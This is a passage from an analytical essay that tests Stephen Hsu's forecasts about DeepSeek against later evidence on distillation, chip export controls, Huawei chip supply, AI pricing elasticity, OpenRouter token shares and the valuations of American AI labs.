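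Distillation would also weaken Hsu's case for Chinese parity. A lab that trains on Claude's answers has to wait for Claude to be built, and it will fall further behind if Anthropic blocks its access. *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* adds that distilled models do well on benchmarks and common tasks but worse on unusual ones, so benchmarks would understate the gap. V4 Pro's scores fit that description, but they would also fit it if DeepSeek had simply concentrated on the well-known benchmarks. GLM-5.2 came about as close to the frontier as V4 Pro did, although Anthropic had not accused its maker of distilling Claude.

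Anthropic can see who uses Claude, so it has the best evidence of what happened. It also sells a competing product, and Amodei had been campaigning for tighter chip controls since January 2025, so Anthropic benefits on both counts if people believe that Chinese labs depend on American models. Those interests are a good reason to want the account records published, but they don't justify assuming the records are false. Distillation cannot explain everything in any case, since it doesn't account for DeepSeek's savings in training, and R1-Zero learned to reason from questions with checkable answers.

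### Hsu's case against the controls

Discussing export controls in January 2025, Hsu argued that good models needed much less compute than people had assumed, and that Huawei would soon make enough chips, of sufficient quality, to keep Chinese labs competitive. He also said that the Chinese company iFlytek had already trained a strong model without Nvidia's help, and that the Chinese government would make sure DeepSeek did not run short of chips. He also debated the controls that year with Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on China, in The Spectator's podcast episode *Have America's chips controls backfired?*

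DeepSeek's success was a poor test of strict controls, because the company had trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that if Washington had acted faster, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, a chip with 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100. On the same number of H20s, V3's training run of about 54 days would have taken roughly a year.

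Huang suggested that DeepSeek and other small Chinese labs had lacked money more than chips. Liang had already told an interviewer the opposite in July 2024: "Money has never been the problem for us ..."

Hsu was right that a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper to train. But every lab can make the same savings, and DeepSeek had published its methods. Allen argued in the CSIS paper that American labs would gain more from those methods because they could apply them to far more chips. Elon Musk's company xAI already had 200,000 chips in a single data centre in Memphis. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, argued by analogy that if you had Einstein, you would still want more copies of him, and an hour of his time instead of a minute. On this view, efficiency lets a lab with few chips match last year's best models, but labs with many chips will still build the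 better models that follow.

Lennart Heim of RAND expected the effects of the controls to come later. In a commentary that Longterm Wiki reproduces, he pointed out that China was still running data centres from before the restrictions, with tens of thousands of chips each, and would have trouble expanding them. The controls would matter a great deal if training the next generation of models took 100,000 chips, and even if it didn't, Chinese companies would still have fewer chips for serving customers. In early 2025, DeepSeek stopped accepting new users for a time. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought a shortage of computing capacity was far more likely.

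### Huawei's chips

In the January episode, Hsu asked Huang how Huawei's chips compared with Nvidia's. Huang likened the Ascend 910B to the A800 and the newer 910C to the H800. He roughly estimated from ByteDance's stated purchase plans that Huawei could sell 1.5 million AI chips to Chinese firms in 2025. Hsu concluded that if labs had millions of 910Cs within a year or two, any disadvantage was "definitely not going to be decisive".

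Much of this supply came from Taiwan, not from China's own factories. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made over two million 910B dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, for shell companies acting for Huawei. This broke the export rules. A 910C needs two dies, and about a quarter of the chips failed in final assembly, so the stockpile was good for perhaps 750,000 of them. Huang's forecast is therefore not absurd, particularly if he was counting 910Bs as well. But Huawei could use up that stockpile only once. At SMIC, which would have to replace it, CSIS put the yield at around 20 per cent. (In 2023 Huang had guessed 70 to 80 per cent for SMIC's phone processors, which are smaller and so easier to make without a defect.)

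Memory then became the tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of very fast memory beside the processor, and in December 2024 Washington stopped foreign makers from selling the advanced kinds to China. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified this memory as the bottleneck. Huang had been more hopeful, because the Chinese memory maker CXMT had just reached the generation of technology that he thought it needed. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and would have 11 times as much in 2028. It expected Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Multiplying the two 2028 figures puts Huawei's output at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's.

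Huawei's own target for 2026 was about 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips, which The Deep Dive's *Huawei Eyes $12 Billion in AI Chip Revenue* predicted would not meet demand. That target is half of what Huang had forecast for the previous year, though the 950PR is a better chip and not the only one Huawei sells.

China has also built a prototype EUV machine, in a project that CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire* compares to the making of the atomic bomb. A prototype is far from mass production, and Epoch AI describes Huawei as stuck on five-to-seven-nanometre-class processes. Huawei hopes to get round this by stacking circuits vertically, but the first Ascend chip to use the technique is not due until 2030.

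Huang's comparison with the H800 was too generous for training. DeepSeek reportedly tested the 910C and found it delivered about 60 per cent of an H100's performance at inference, the work of answering users, but was unattractive for training. It also thought Huawei's software was years from being a viable alternative. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses the 60 per cent figure in a passage about training, which makes Huawei's chip look better than it is.

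By 2026 DeepSeek was using Huawei's chips much more. It adapted V4 to run on them, which reportedly delayed the model by months, and Reuters reported that some of the training was done on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to the leaked transcript, DeepSeek had received about 16,000 Huawei chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) calculated that these could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and do much of its post-training, but he found nothing to establish that DeepSeek had pre-trained V4 on them. He estimated that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three Ascend 950DTs in inference and eight to ten in training.

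### Training without Nvidia

Hsu offered iFlytek as proof that Chinese labs could do without Nvidia. He believed its latest model was the first trained entirely on Huawei hardware, and said its benchmark results were among the best in the world. He concluded that it was "clearly possible for them to keep pace" using only Chinese chips. Huang added that iFlytek had been under American sanctions for years and had no choice but to use Huawei's Ascend chips.

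One good model shows that the chips work, but whether a country can keep pace using them depends on how many it can make and how long each training run takes. The delivery company Meituan provided a better example in June 2026 when it announced LongCat 2.0, trained on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. LongCat uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on over 35 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as V3 needed. Cunningham inferred from the chips' small memory that they were in the old 910B class, and estimated that the final run took about 33 days.

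LongCat shows that large-scale training on Chinese chips is possible, as Hsu argued. But on independent benchmarks it performs about as well as models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well short of the frontier. Cunningham also calculated that training a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, and about five days on the same number of GB300s. The final training run may account for only a fifth of a project's computing, or less, so slower chips also limit how many ideas a lab can try.

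### Would the state supply the compute?

Shortly before the January episode, Liang had met China's premier, Li Qiang. Hsu found it very plausible that DeepSeek would "not have any resource limitations going forward". He said he had talked with "very high level people" in China about government and industry planning compute together. Huang pointed to the large public data centres China was building under its East Data West Compute programme.

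The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* describes a one-trillion-yuan ($139 billion) plan for AI data centres that China announced at about the same time. In 2026, DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round, from investors that included a state AI fund.

The chips were harder to get. According to the minutes that Zhang saw, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips in July 2026, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. This is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis' estimate that DeepSeek and its parent already had 50,000 such chips in early 2025, even though many of those were weak H20s. Liang reportedly said that the largest models now used some 800 billion parameters for each token, compared with tens of billions in China's best, and that DeepSeek could not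 afford to train one that size even with all its new money. "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," he said.

According to passages quoted in the Hacker News discussion, Liang needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model, had received 16,000, and expected the shortage to last at least three years. He thought well of the chips. Hsu's forecast about the state was therefore half right. Beijing backed DeepSeek, but eighteen months later its founder was still complaining about the shortage of chips, as he had in 2024.

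By July 2026 Hsu had changed his own account, without presenting it as a change. He said that Chinese labs typically had less access to compute because of sanctions, and also because the AI boom was bigger in America and investors there had more to spend. "For whatever reason, the Chinese are operating under more resource constraints," he said. Liang's reported remarks support both explanations. He told investors that China put less capital into AI, and that even a well-funded company couldn't find enough chips to buy. If he was right about the chip shortage, more investment alone would not have closed the gap, and the controls were still limiting DeepSeek's supply.

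## What did Hsu expect cheap open models to do to American AI companies?

In January 2025, Hsu thought DeepSeek's prices had undermined American plans for giant data centres, and that OpenAI might soon lose business customers to open models. By July 2026, he was also warning investors that expected stock-market valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic might be far too high.

### The Stargate argument

R1 came out at about the time OpenAI, SoftBank and their partners were promoting Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, power supplies and Nvidia chips. Hsu found the coincidence funny. He said that if inference would cost 30 or 100 times less than the planners had thought, "surely that would affect your planning for a 500 billion dollar decadal project". He saw no sign that anyone had redone the calculations. He concluded that the planners had no solid projections to begin with,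 and called the whole business the "AI infrastructure grift".

Hsu recorded the conversation less than a week after R1's release, which left little time for anyone to revise a $500 billion plan. The planners may also have had little reason to revise it. Amodei guessed that costs fall fourfold a year, which would make them about thirty times lower in two and a half years. Anyone who had planned a decade of building on that assumption already expected a bigger saving than DeepSeek's.

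The argument also has an unstated premise, that people would not use much more AI when it got cheaper. Suppose the computing needed per answer, and with it the price, falls by a factor of $k$. Economists describe the response of buyers with an elasticity, $\varepsilon$, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one per cent. If $\varepsilon$ is constant, use grows by a factor of $k^{\varepsilon}$, and the total computing needed changes by

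$$\frac{k^{\varepsilon}}{k} = k^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

For a thirtyfold saving, the industry needs one thirtieth of the computing if the elasticity is zero, about 18 per cent if it is 0.5, the same amount as before if it is 1, and 40 per cent more if it is 1.1. The last case is called the Jevons paradox, after the Victorian economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. Hsu's conclusion that Stargate was too big requires an elasticity below one. Huang said near the end of the same conversation that cheap models would be a huge plus for the use of AI, but neither man applied this to Stargate.

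### Did people use more?

The best public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models from different companies. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated an elasticity just above one and concluded that a Jevons effect was unlikely in the short run. Its most credible estimate used daily price differences between companies selling the same model. Some of the response to those differences must have come from buyers who switched sellers without using more AI, so the elasticity for the whole market is probably lower.

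*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) compared different models on the same platform and found that a 10 per cent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, a much weaker relationship. But expensive models are usually better, which hides much of the effect of price. *State of AI* also reports some signs of a Jevons effect among cheap, capable models.

Taken alone, these estimates tend to support Hsu, but the growth in total use does not. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts OpenRouter's volume at 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026, nearly 14,000 times as much. OpenRouter was a young company winning customers, so the whole market cannot have grown that fast. Better models and new uses, such as agents that work through long programming tasks, also raised demand at any given price,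 which a short-run elasticity does not capture.

Buyers also spent the savings on better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold, but the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant. In the journal version, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (2026) explain that firms moved up to more capable models as prices fell. The median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year, according to a passage that asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Hsu had reasoned as if customers would keep wanting o1 and pay a thirtieth as much for it.

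Companies kept building AI infrastructure. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) cites an estimate of $520 billion in capital spending on it for 2025 alone, more than Stargate's entire budget. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. This spending doesn't refute Hsu, since people caught up in a grift would keep spending too, and the relevant evidence is whether customers pay.

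Customers do pay for AI, though estimates of how much vary with what is counted. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar, interviewed in excessreturnspod's *Full Transcript*, put spending on generative AI outside China at $110 billion in the year to June 2026. The Atlanta Fed (2026) surveyed American firms about AI of every kind. The firms expected to spend $2,068 per employee in 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025. The 2026 figure comes to roughly $280 billion across the private sector. Azhar's figure is about a fifth of one year's capital spending, although a data centre should earn money for several years. The demand was real, so "grift" was the wrong word, but nobody had yet shown that the investment would pay off.

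### A Chinese model on American servers

Businesses could take R1 seriously because its weights were open. Huang pointed out that Western companies worry about sending their data to China. An American firm can run the model in its own data centre and sell access to it, and Hsu explained that none of the customer's data then goes back to DeepSeek. DeepSeek also gets none of the customer's money, so a model like R1 can hurt OpenAI's sales without earning its maker much.

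Many firms can offer the same open model, and they compete on price and speed. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies selling inference in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, with more than 20 of them offering some of the same models. The creator of a closed model can keep its price up more easily, because only the creator and the partners it chooses can sell access.

Customers can run the small distilled versions of R1 themselves instead of buying access from a seller. The full model needs several specialised chips, but with each parameter stored in four bits, a distilled version with 32 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. Huang asked why the owner of such a card would keep paying OpenAI. He also complained that OpenAI's service sometimes went down for four hours in the middle of the day, which a company that depends on it can't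 accept.

### The six-month forecast

Hsu's company, SuperFocus, was testing whether DeepSeek's models or other open ones could replace OpenAI's GPT-4o. He said every founder he knew in the same line of work was running similar tests. Huang had tried V3 at work on legal and financial documents. He used prompts written for GPT-4o without adjusting them, and judged the results 90 to 95 per cent as good. Hsu said that six months from then "you could see a huge shift" away from OpenAI's models and towards open ones.

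That gave him first-hand knowledge of what buyers were trying. It also meant he stood to gain from lower prices. His sample consisted of start-up founders, who can switch suppliers more easily than a bank can.

The six months ended in July 2025, when Chinese models had less than 10 per cent of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). Demirer and colleagues found that open models from all countries gained share until August 2025 and then slipped, without passing 30 per cent. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, put open models at about a third of all tokens by late 2025. Chinese open models averaged 13 per cent over the year, up from as little as 1.2 per cent in one week of late 2024.

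Role-play, casual chat and entertainment, which were not the uses Hsu meant, often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens on OpenRouter. Use of Alibaba's Qwen models was closer to his forecast, with programming making up 40 to 60 per cent of their tokens.

Trying a model often did not lead a firm to rely on it. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models gave more than 90 per cent of their work to one of them. Nagle and Yue calculated that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and scored at least as well. They suggested that switching costs, trust in a brand or wariness of foreign models kept customers on closed models, but could not distinguish between these explanations. The closed models may also have been better at the customers' actual work in ways that benchmarks did not measure.

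OpenRouter doesn't record the use of models that people run on their own machines. Downloads are a rough measure of that use, because many people download a model and never run it seriously. Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that total downloads of Chinese open models had passed those of American ones by August 2025, and that the lead had grown to over 400 million by March 2026.

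The shift Hsu described reached American companies on OpenRouter about a year late. By July 2026 Chinese models accounted for around 60 per cent of those companies' tokens, according to Bloomberg figures reported by eWeek. *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46% of US Enterprise Token* (Park, 2026) cites a lower count from CNBC, with at least 30 per cent in every week since early February and a peak of 46 per cent. Either figure is several times the share of a year earlier.

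### From tokens to share prices

In his solo episode that July, Hsu argued that because of this trend, investors might be overvaluing American AI companies. Programmers who run teams of AI agents can use millions of tokens on one project, so they had begun to send easier tasks to cheap Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and keep the expensive American ones for the hardest. He said most of OpenRouter's recent growth had gone to Chinese models, while the number of tokens from American ones was "kind of flat". OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of about $1 trillion each. If investors were counting on growth that would go to Chinese models instead, Hsu said, a fair valuation might be much lower. He gave the example of $300 billion, which he said would still be an amazing achievement for a company a few years old.

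Hsu himself warned that tokens are not money, because American models might cost five or ten times as much per token. Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose that American tokens cost ten times as much and all the growth over some period is Chinese:

| | Price per million tokens | Weekly tokens before | Weekly tokens after | Weekly revenue before | Weekly revenue after |
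|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American models | $5.00 | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | $50 million | $50 million |
| Chinese models | $0.50 | 2 trillion | 15 trillion | $1 million | $7.5 million |

Chinese models end up with 60 per cent of the tokens and 13 per cent of the revenue. If the price gap were only fivefold, they would have 23 per cent of the revenue.

How much the American companies lost in this example depends on why people bought the extra 13 trillion tokens. At American prices, those tokens would have brought in $65 million a week. But if customers wanted them only because they were cheap, the American companies lost nothing. This creates a tension between Hsu's two arguments. Stargate looked too big in January 2025 only if low prices would not create much new use. But the more new use they created, the less revenue OpenAI and Anthropic lost to the Chinese growth of 2026. Hsu could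 still be right about the valuations, because cheap rivals can also force the American companies to cut their prices, and he mentioned pricing power.

Use of American models on OpenRouter grew after the flat period. They had about 5.5 trillion tokens a week in June 2026. By the second week of September they had 21.8 trillion, compared with 61.2 trillion for Chinese models, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). In the week to 22 November, the nine most popular models were six Chinese models with a total of 111 trillion tokens and three American models with 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Those nine accounted for only 130 of the week's 210 trillion tokens, so the full American total was probably higher.

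Four models with "Flash" in their names, a common label for small, cheap versions, supplied over 90 per cent of the 111 trillion. Yicai Global concluded that Chinese companies were still struggling to make money from their traffic.

### How much of the market does OpenRouter show?

Nagle and Yue put OpenRouter at only just under 1 per cent of the inference market in 2025, and Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu (2026), in *AI Premium*, put it at about 2 per cent of the tokens used worldwide. OpenRouter's data leave out ChatGPT subscriptions and whatever companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic or through a cloud provider. Its customers can change models by editing one line of code, so they probably respond to price more than most buyers do. OpenRouter is therefore a bad measure of market share, though it might still be an early sign of what other buyers will do.

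The sums are small too. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimated OpenRouter's own annualised revenue in July 2026 at $140 million. OpenRouter charges a fee of about 5.5 per cent, so its customers were spending perhaps $2.5 billion a year on tokens.

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. The totals are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI does not.

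These figures make it unlikely that Chinese models had already captured most of the growth, though there were some signs of a slowdown. Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter revenue growth fell from 144 per cent to 47 per cent. Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely moved in two months, though the company said it was growing rapidly. OpenAI could have been losing business to Anthropic as easily as to DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic both made operating losses in the third quarter, so they had little room to cut prices.

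*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) broadly supports Hsu's worry. It finds that competition from open models mainly affects companies that sell access to a model, whose profit margins may shrink before they can build other advantages. It cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted programming cost about $10 with a leading American model and under 50 cents with DeepSeek.

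Hsu's figure of $300 billion now looks low for Anthropic, at only about four times the company's annualised third-quarter revenue. A $1 trillion valuation would be nearly fifteen times that revenue. To justify it, Anthropic would have to keep growing quickly and start making large profits while its competitors charge a fraction of its prices.
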